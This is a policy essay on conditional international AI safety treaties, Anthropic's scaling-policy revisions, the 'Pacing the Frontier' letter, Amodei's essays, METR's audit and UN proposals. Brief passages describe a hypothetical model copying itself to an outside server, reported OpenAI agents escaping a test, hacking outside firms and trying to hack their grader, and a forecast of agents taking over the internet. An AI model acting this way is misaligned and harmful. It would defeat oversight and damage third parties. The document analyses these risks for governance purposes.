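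Most of the proposals start from a compute threshold but set it at very different levels. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may build models, and a few add a third, above which nobody may. The figures below are in floating-point operations, and the two for Miotti and Wasil come from separate papers.

| Proposal | Rules begin at | Joint laboratory only, from | Ban from |
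|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | – |
| Tolga Bilge | 10²³ | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | – | – |
| Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues | – | More than "tolerable" risk | "Unacceptable" risk |

The lowest threshold is one ten-thousandth of the highest. PauseAI sets the highest threshold even though it wants a halt, so the threshold alone is a poor guide to how strict a proposal is. The rules that apply above it matter as much. PauseAI also considers a model's size and whether its developers expect it to exceed GPT-4, but admits that a criterion based on expectations would be hard to enforce.

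The writers also disagree about the legal form. Miotti, Wasil, Bilge and PauseAI want a treaty that creates a new international body. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos prefer a framework convention, in which states accept general duties first and add detailed protocols later, as they did for climate change. This lets states commit firmly on some matters and loosely on others. But a convention can become too broad, so they advise listing the protocols and a timetable at the start. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect no binding agreement soon and would build on existing organisations and voluntary declarations. Scholefield and her co-authors chose a treaty because the risks are severe and cross borders.

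Any of these agreements would depend on five supporting processes. The first is building scientific consensus. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis want several complementary reports, since countries differ in their priorities. They also want the UN's scientific panel to cover benefits as well as risks, to keep as many governments as possible involved. The second process is setting standards. The established international bodies write them slowly, and Kristina Fort thinks the safety institutes could do it faster, though other countries might regard the results as less legitimate. The treaty's three co-authors accept that some of this work may have to happen outside the established bodies to save time.

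Merlin Stein and colleagues divide audit work by sensitivity. Private firms could run standard tests with ordinary user access, while public bodies with security clearance would examine a model's inner workings. The British and American institutes had already jointly tested one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Even so, an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, and would then have to trust foreign institutes' reports on the rest.

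Verification relies mainly on tracking computer chips. The paper ranks the methods by feasibility. Customs and financial records come first, followed by remote sensing of data centres from their heat and electricity use, then inspections, and finally devices inside the chips, which need more research and might require replacing hardware already in use. As an incentive to join, the co-authors favour trade and a share in AI's benefits over a joint research programme. One study they cite found that treaties have worked better when they concerned trade or finance and had means of enforcement.

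### The recommended design

Under the recommended treaty, the institutes would set a compute threshold above which every model would come under oversight. They could add other measures to the threshold and revise it over time. Public bodies would test each model during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms would check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture, meaning whether staff prioritize safety in practice. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use. States would monitor the chip supply and allow inspections, perhaps by an international body. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, through malfunction or malicious use, its home state would have to ensure that development paused.

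The last provision is broader than the promise in TIME, which concerned only loss of control. A model that remained under human control but could help someone build a biological weapon could also trigger a pause. The treaty would contain no exemption for a joint international laboratory, although several of the proposals in the review depend on one. It would "ideally" cover military models as well. That wording is weak for an important requirement, because a government could otherwise move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

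Barten's TIME article counted China among the countries with a safety institute. Scholefield and colleagues correct this, noting that China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work. If a treaty requires China's participation and gives its central decision to the institutes, the parties would first have to agree which of these organisations represents China.

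### One training run under the treaty

Suppose an American company rents a data centre to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁶. This threshold is only illustrative, because the paper recommends no figure. The institutes would also have to decide which computation to count. Specialists disagree about whether to include computation used to improve a model after its main training or to run it for users. A developer could stay below the threshold by shifting work to whichever stage was not counted.

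The cloud provider sees the company's use rising and reports it to the government's designated authority. If the company owned its data centre, no provider could make the report, and officials would have to rely on chip sales, electricity use or inspections. Once the report arrives, the institutes require a test after every 10²⁶ operations. The treaty would let them approve the intervals between tests but does not set a maximum. Meanwhile, a private firm finds the company's security adequate.

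The first two tests are uneventful. At the third, the model copies itself to an outside server in three of 20 attempts, and the testers cannot tell whether it would do so in ordinary use. Two sentences of the paper lead to different results here. According to one, the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, so the company must wait because they are not convinced. According to the next, states should ensure a pause if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable. The institutes have not determined this, so training continues. They may ask for a safety case, but the treaty would not always require one. They would also decide how much risk is unacceptable.

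After another week of tests, the British and Japanese institutes conclude that the model is too dangerous. The American institute, which had the fullest access, disagrees. Scholefield and her co-authors do not say whether a majority would be enough, whether the home institute has a veto, or how much weight to give an institute that has only read the report. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a later paper on how such agreements might end, considers the related problem that signatories and an expert council may weigh dangers differently, such as mass unemployment against AI systems that escape control. The signatories as a group may also be more or less cautious than their experts.

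The paper's abstract gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but its detailed provisions give states final responsibility for enforcement. An order to an American company would therefore come from the US government, and the treaty names no penalty if the American institute gives in to pressure and the government doesn't issue one. The paper describes trade as a promising incentive but doesn't include it in the provisions.

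If Washington orders a pause, the paper's version applies to the development of the model in question, whereas the version in TIME applied to any potentially unsafe training in the country. Under the paper's narrower version, a competitor two weeks behind with a similar model could continue until its own next test. The paused company would also keep its partly trained model and could perhaps use it for its own research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a much stricter treaty, calls for controls on running models as well as training them once a system can cause a catastrophe when used or do much of the work of AI development.

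The paper sets no condition for ending the pause. Presumably the company could resume once it had convinced the institutes, but they might disagree about that too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests treating a scientific consensus that the risk has fallen far enough as a sign that restrictions can end. The risk might fall because alignment research improved or society became more resistant to cyberattacks and economic upheaval. That may take years, so a pause that began with three successes in 20 attempts could become close to a moratorium.

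### Why a sceptic might sign

Barten's case against an immediate pause was partly political. He wrote in TIME that human-level AI might still be a long way off, and that many people found a global halt unacceptable while the technology was doing a lot of good. He was confident that all AI in 2024 was far below the danger level, so the treaty would not affect it. The treaty also would not affect future single-purpose systems, such as those for climate modelling or drug discovery.

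Metacast's *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025) transcribes a May 2025 interview with the London Futurists podcast in which Barten explained his own position. He supported the campaign for a pause, but said he would find it hard to order one even if he had the power, because AI was probably not yet dangerous enough and the economic reasons to continue were strong. He did not have these doubts about the conditional treaty.

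Barten thinks the treaty solves two problems. The first is coordination, since the United States and China may each be willing to stop only if the other does. The second is timing, since people who expect dangerous AI in two years and people who expect it in 20 can sign the same text if it requires no one to stop until the danger is close. One of the hosts suggested that even someone who thought AI would never escape control should be able to sign. Barten agreed, and said that a person who doubts AI will become so capable has "no rational reason" to refuse.

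This is the most attractive argument for the treaty, and it is partly right. Someone who believes the condition will never arise should object much less to a conditional halt than to an immediate one. If that person is mistaken, the treaty also works as insurance, and it restrains rivals as well. But signing is not free, even for a sceptic who turns out to be correct. The cost is roughly

*c* + *f* × *p*

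where *c* is the cost of oversight, *f* is the chance that the institutes order a pause by mistake, and *p* is the cost of that pause. Barten's argument treats both parts of the sum as close to zero.

The burden of oversight begins as soon as the treaty takes effect. Even a harmless model above the threshold must undergo audits, and its developer has to show outsiders how it works. Governments have to track chips and admit inspectors, possibly foreign ones. Most countries would bear little of this burden because they have no frontier developers. The United States and China would bear the most, and the treaty cannot work without them.

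The chance of a mistaken pause depends on the test and the judge. Righetti's doubts about what a passed test proves apply here, and Scholefield and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. If a developer must convince the institutes that its model is safe, a harmless model could stay on hold only because its safety is hard to prove. A sceptic who considers the institutes' staff alarmist would put *f* quite high, and so could have a rational reason not to sign even if certain that AI is safe.

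The treaty's appeal to sceptics also depends on what they doubt. Barten had in mind people who doubt that AI will become very capable. Others expect very capable AI but believe that people will control it easily. They should expect models to reach the levels that alarm the institutes, and would see the resulting pause as a serious mistake. A third group accepts the danger but doubts that China or the United States would comply. They worry that a pause would bind only the honest side, and the low chance of needing one does little to reassure them.

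*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the same choice in terms of self-interest, and in its model a moratorium benefits a state once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the other stakes. What governments do depends on how large they believe that harm would be. The conditional treaty tries to collect their signatures before they agree on this. But when the institutes raise the alarm, a government that still thinks the harm would be small will want to ignore them, and only its treaty obligation will hold it back. That obligation has some force, though perhaps not much if withdrawal is easy.

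The paper itself does not rely on sceptics signing. It acknowledges that an agreement may first require the public and policymakers to see the risk differently, and that people may respond only after concrete harm. It therefore recommends mandatory incident reporting for companies and voluntary reporting for citizens, so that evidence of harm can build support. This position is more cautious than Barten's argument in the podcast, and probably more realistic.

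### Objections and replies

When Barten posted the article on LessWrong, under the title *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, one reader asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Supporters of the stricter superintelligence treaty raise a similar objection to pausing later. They argue that nobody knows where the catastrophic threshold lies, so states should set conservative limits now rather than risk overshooting it.

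Barten's statements strengthen this objection. In the podcast he hoped that capabilities would rise gradually, giving opinion time to shift, and called a fast rise "quite dangerous". But in TIME he gave the possibility of a sudden leap as his reason for preparing a treaty early. A leap between two audits could take a model from acceptable to uncontrollable before anyone tested it. The treaty can handle this only if the institutes test often and set the limit well below the dangerous level, as Anthropic tried to do with the margin in its first policy. The paper lets the institutes decide how often to test and where to set the limit.

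The same reader quoted Barten's claim that signatories would have an interest in verifying each other's compliance, and asked "How, exactly?" The paper lists customs records, satellites and inspections, which partly answers the question.

In the podcast, one of the hosts asked what hope there was of controlling AI when states had struggled to contain even nuclear weapons. Barten considered the nuclear treaties a relative success, since nobody had fought a nuclear war in 70 years. The host called that a miracle, after at least six near misses, and pointed out that AI becomes cheaper every year while nuclear weapons do not. Barten answered that regulation should target the supply chain, because advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, including a single German company that makes the mirrors for chipmaking machines. He did not think anyone could control a person who builds AI on a home computer.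 Regulating the supply chain works for now because the largest models need enormous numbers of chips, but it will become less effective as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Scholefield and colleagues also expect verification to become harder if computing power spreads.

Another LessWrong reader thought it strange that Barten had counted people around Trump as potential allies. The reader argued that these people took advanced AI seriously because they wanted the United States to build it before China. Barten did not disagree, but answered that understanding how powerful AI could become is often the first step towards worrying about it. That understanding can equally lead people to join the race, and Barten conceded that it might increase the risk in other ways.

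A more sympathetic reader wanted draft treaty language. Barten promised a more detailed paper, and it contains a page or two of provisions, each with a short explanation. A negotiator would still need articles on voting, withdrawal, disputes and the end of a pause. The podcast's hosts also asked whether states would sign anything before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Barten was unsure but took some hope from the European Union, whose code for AI companies already required something like a responsible scaling policy.

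### The campaign after March 2025

Barten made his most direct appeal to the two necessary signatories in May 2025, after Washington and Beijing agreed to reduce tariffs temporarily. In *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, published in the South China Morning Post, he urged Xi Jinping and Trump to negotiate a conditional treaty during the talks. China would have to join the network of safety institutes, which had excluded it. In return, shared rules on computing power could replace unilateral US export controls. This would be a real gain for China and a much more concrete inducement than anything in the paper, so Washington might see it as a concession.

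Barten said in the podcast that there was "giant support" among people who work on existential risk, with disagreement mainly over details such as whether a network of institutes or one central organisation should decide. He acknowledged that PauseAI and StopAI did not share his approach. The response on LessWrong suggests less interest. His three posts there about the TIME article, the paper and the newspaper appeal received between 10 and 15 points each and ten comments in all, while his August 2023 post on regulation and alignment had received 65 points and 39 comments. Forum points are poor evidence of what governments think, but LessWrong readers were one of the audiences most likely to care. The call to prohibit superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it.

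The campaign was also small. In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which accompanied the paper, Existential Risk Observatory said it was short of funds and asked for donations. The foundation planned to study the risks the treaty leaves out, and whether a well-behaved AI could defend against a hostile one. Barten saw low public awareness as the main obstacle, because politicians had told him they would like to act but could not sell the issue to their voters. In the foundation's latest survey, 18 per cent of people named AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction, compared with 7 and 5 per cent in the two earlier surveys.

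Barten was also among the first signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, according to its *Individual Signatories* list. His foundation worked with PauseAI, despite their disagreement over timing, on TakeOverBench, a website that tries to show how far AI is from being able to take over. *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, describes another project, which starts by reviewing how researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe and aims at consensus among them. Both projects bear on the question the treaty leaves to the institutes, because testers who disagree about how a loss of control would happen will also disagree about how close a model is to one.

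Governments showed little sign of adopting the treaty in 2026. In February, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". In September, Wagman's *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) argued for a pact similar to Barten's, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and said it would not require the two countries to trust each other. The same month, the United States and China agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system could carry the warning that a conditional treaty needs, but neither government would have to halt a training run after receiving a warning.

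## Company thresholds in 2026 and the calls to slow development

Barten wanted governments to promise what Anthropic had promised in 2023, that training would stop if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic rewrote that promise in February 2026, as its models approached one of the thresholds in its policy, for AI that speeds up AI research. Over the following months, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown to begin at once. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

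### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not ordinarily depend on what other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced it with one set of measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do and another that it thinks the whole industry should take at each capability threshold. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally".

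Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, which it describes in an appendix about competitors. First, if it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This first promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

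The appendix does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell whether its competitors are careful, so the company has made no promise to delay in that case. It therefore promises to pause alone only if it is so far ahead that it would lose relatively little by pausing. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to set the rules aside in an extreme emergency because of a reckless competitor. Under version 3, Anthropic owes a delay in a close race only if none of its competitors is reckless. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but every company has that freedom even without a written policy.

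Anthropic had already made its Responsible Scaling Policy less exact before version 3. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety margin from its tests, because the science could not support a precise figure, and extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models of the level below. Two weeks before version 3 appeared, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

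The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. The report must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the analysis is adequate. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the danger from other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. If Anthropic withholds important parts of a report that covers a highly capable model, an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company must see nearly all of the report and publish an opinion.

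Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in version 3.1 Anthropic chose overall progress. It did not regard this as a significant change. The two readings differ greatly, because researchers have to become many times more productive before overall progress doubles.

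### Why Anthropic rewrote it

Anthropic's main argument is that a developer pausing alone could make the world less safe. If others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. The company said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

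When Anthropic announced the new policy, it also assessed the first two. It said they had led it to build better safeguards, including filters that block advice on biological weapons, and that it had put the level 3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic had also hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, and this largely did not happen.

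One reason was that the thresholds proved much more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of the kind that Righetti and Karnofsky had recommended, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies were finished. Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure how high the risk was, it had little evidence to show a sceptical government.

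Political priorities had also moved towards growth and competitiveness. The highest levels of the old policy might have required security that no company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would go against the policy's intent.

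Anthropic deserves some credit for saying openly that it would not keep the old promise, before a threshold forced it to decide. The collective-action argument is also serious, but every developer in a close race can use it, and if all of them accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since it says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. That is an argument for regulation, and until regulation exists, the weakest commitment applies to the most dangerous stage of development.

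The risk reports were supposed to make up some of the difference. In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in the first report, from February, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could accelerate research substantially at an earlier stage.

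### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed. Willison (2026) lists 1,324 names, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever.

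Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Their position is almost purely conditional. The letter shares a subject with the 2023 pause letter but does not ask anyone to stop, which explains how so many people with a stake in rapid progress could sign it. A week later, the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer supported the letter and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026).

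By then OpenAI had already paused its own model training for a while. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company was forced to do so after its agents broke out of a test and hacked outside companies in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as adding that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society can adapt. The pause followed an accident that rattled Altman, whereas if-then commitments are meant to trigger a pause before an accident happens.

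### Amodei's September essay

In mid-September, Amodei went further than the letter. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He said two things had convinced him over the preceding few months. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

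The July attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worried that a group of agents with the same motives but greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He thought that in six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are rough because the forecast is based on one incident and a trend.

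He did not think the people who asked for a pause in 2023 were right at the time. In his view, researchers could have done little with the extra time, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he argued, researchers could see in existing models what can go wrong, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is persuasive about alignment research but less so about institutions, because governments could have used the earlier years to write laws and train inspectors without waiting for models that could deceive.

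Amodei proposed action at three levels, which need not follow in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.
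- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Amodei said pacing means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He was explicit that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. He did not say what rate of progress would be slow enough.

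### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had begun work inside Anthropic a month before the essay. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied employee surveys, staffing, training computation and the test scores of released and unreleased models. They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models.

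They published their findings on 5 November. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

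Adding models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The unreleased models also matter because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change in speed. Nobody outside the company could have ruled this out, which is a good argument for giving evaluators access to unreleased models.

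METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may well be smaller in messier work.

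A doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger change for researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on the amount of training computation multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose computation grows at rate *c* and methods improve at rate *m*. If *c* stays the same and total progress doubles, methods must improve faster by a factor of

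2 + *c*/*m*

which is about 2.5 to 3 if computation had been growing between half as fast as methods and equally fast. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour must grow by the square of the acceleration. Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up, Cotra arrives at a factor of four to nine. She raises this to perhaps ten because the easier discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12. The agreement is interesting but weak support, since METR itself had criticised an earlier staff survey and Cotra's assumptions are deliberately simple.

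Readers cannot check the most important part of METR's reasoning. Under their arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". White later told Byrne that the company wanted to avoid speeding up its rivals. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the full version would not necessarily settle the matter.

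### A threshold met in expectation

Anthropic was selling shares to the public at the time and had to tell investors about its risks. In its filing with the US securities regulator, it first wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the progress it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

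The policy's wording allowed this. According to Cotra, the July version's threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Counting expected progress is sensible in an early-warning system because it leaves time to prepare. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to confirm or dispute than a measurement, and the company both forms the expectation and decides when to announce it.

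Cotra read METR's assessment and the policy as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold of two, but the confidence interval includes values on both sides, so the numbers alone do not settle whether Anthropic crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, the announcement came almost four months late. Although the threshold was numerical, applying it left an ambiguity like the one Anthropic had found in tests of biology.

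The response Anthropic had attached to this threshold in February was mainly monitoring, research and disclosure. Anthropic would run ambitious projects to improve security, keep central records of all important development work and use AI to search them for signs of trouble. It would also test systematically how its models tend to behave, improve its own attempts to break its safeguards, and publish risk reports with outside review. The revisions it announced up to May did not change this list. Some of the work was under way before November. Anthropic had started the security projects by April, METR had reviewed the August risk report, and the central records existed, although AISI's letter later showed that people had read few of the flagged records.

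Its recommendations for the industry at the same threshold are far stricter. A developer should be able to make a strong case that even users backed by leading states could not do much more harm with its models, that its own chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models have no dangerous goals. If AISI's directors were right about the limits of current alignment methods, no company could have made a strong case for the last of these, and making the recommendations binding would have stopped development.

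Anthropic's two promises to delay did not clearly apply either. OpenAI had just rated its newest model "High" for self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence that nobody else was close. It also lacked strong evidence that all its competitors had contained the risk. Anthropic had announced that it expected AI to double the speed of progress, and it could keep training without breaking the February version of its policy.

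### The November essay

On 30 November, the day Burnham read from AISI's letter in Parliament, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law for frontier AI with five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and the fifth principle concerned the pace of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wanted to pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips, which offered Beijing less than Barten's suggestion that shared rules might replace those controls.

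Anthropic also took steps of its own. It had been working with embedded evaluators since September. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

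The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposed for the law. It also slows research by less than 14 days, since researchers can keep using the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared pacing to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have said 85 rather than 50. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off, and the waits would then add up to 12 weeks. Investors did not seem alarmed by the cost, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, although share prices move for many reasons.

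The six-week delay is probably the more substantial step, because it postpones a whole model. But it is a single decision that Anthropic presented as voluntary, and it sets no rule for the model after that. Anthropic still went beyond what version 3 of its policy required by accepting some delay during a close race with OpenAI, without a law or a matching promise from OpenAI.

The texts of 2026 mix conditions with immediate demands:

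| Text | Depends on later evidence or events | Applies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy | Delay, in two situations that depend on competitors; outside review of a redacted report on a highly capable model | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| Pacing the Frontier | Slowing down, if it becomes necessary | Building the tools to do so |
| Amodei's September essay | Coordination with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify it | Slower gains in capability; embedded evaluators |
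| Amodei's November essay | Stopping, if Anthropic came to believe that nobody can build AI safely | A 14-day wait, a later start for the next model, and a call for legislation |

The employees wanted to be able to slow down if necessary. Less than two months after their letter, Amodei thought that slowing down had become necessary. But he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. His remaining condition was that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed in safe AI. This is a statement of intent, with no test or outside judge, and is much vaguer than the 2023 policy.

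Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that companies should not set their own pace at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it did not delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and that the proposals all benefit the company and can be revised if they get in its way. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors matter because the state requires them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and earn a fraction of what its staff earn, will tend to end up working for it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Amodei answers that a leading company can show that responsible practices work, and that competition for staff and customers then pushes others to adopt them. By November he was also calling for laws to require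 evaluators and speed limits. METR's conduct supports Amodei up to a point, since it took no money and published a finding that Anthropic's own risk report had not reached. But Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see, and only a law could take that decision away from it.

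## The United Nations and heads of government on a stronger international institution

A national law can require a company to show evidence to its own government, but it gives other governments no right to see it. In September 2024 a group of UN advisers considered an international institution with similar powers. They did not recommend creating one yet, but described circumstances in which it might become necessary. Two years later, leaders from 20 countries asked UN members to explore the idea. By then the UN had a scientific panel that could warn governments about AI, but it had no body that could make them respond.

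### The advisers' report of 2024

António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for 12 months from 26 October 2023, the day Sunak explained why Britain would not rush to regulate. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Members spoke for themselves, not their employers. The body presented its final report as a majority consensus and did not expect any member to endorse every point, so the report committed no government to anything.

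That report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. Its members had compared seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 belonged to none. They made seven recommendations for immediate action:

- an international scientific panel to report every year on what AI can do, its benefits and its risks
- a policy dialogue between governments and other interested groups, twice a year
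- an exchange through which standards bodies and companies could align their technical standards
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers
- a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and models
- a framework for governing and sharing the data used to train AI
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to hold the other parts together

Several of these are mainly about spreading the benefits of AI, and the panel and the dialogue matter most for a conditional scheme. The panel would supply evidence, including special reports when new risks emerged. At the dialogue, states could volunteer information about AI incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their agencies.

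The members also discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. The people they consulted expected anything from boundless prosperity to extinction, and the members wrote that they did not know which future was more likely. They preferred light institutions that could start quickly and learn. They thought that if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, states might need a heavier institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement.

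They gave three examples of what might justify such a move: the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain; the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state; and any sign of emerging superintelligence, which they did not see in the systems of 2024.

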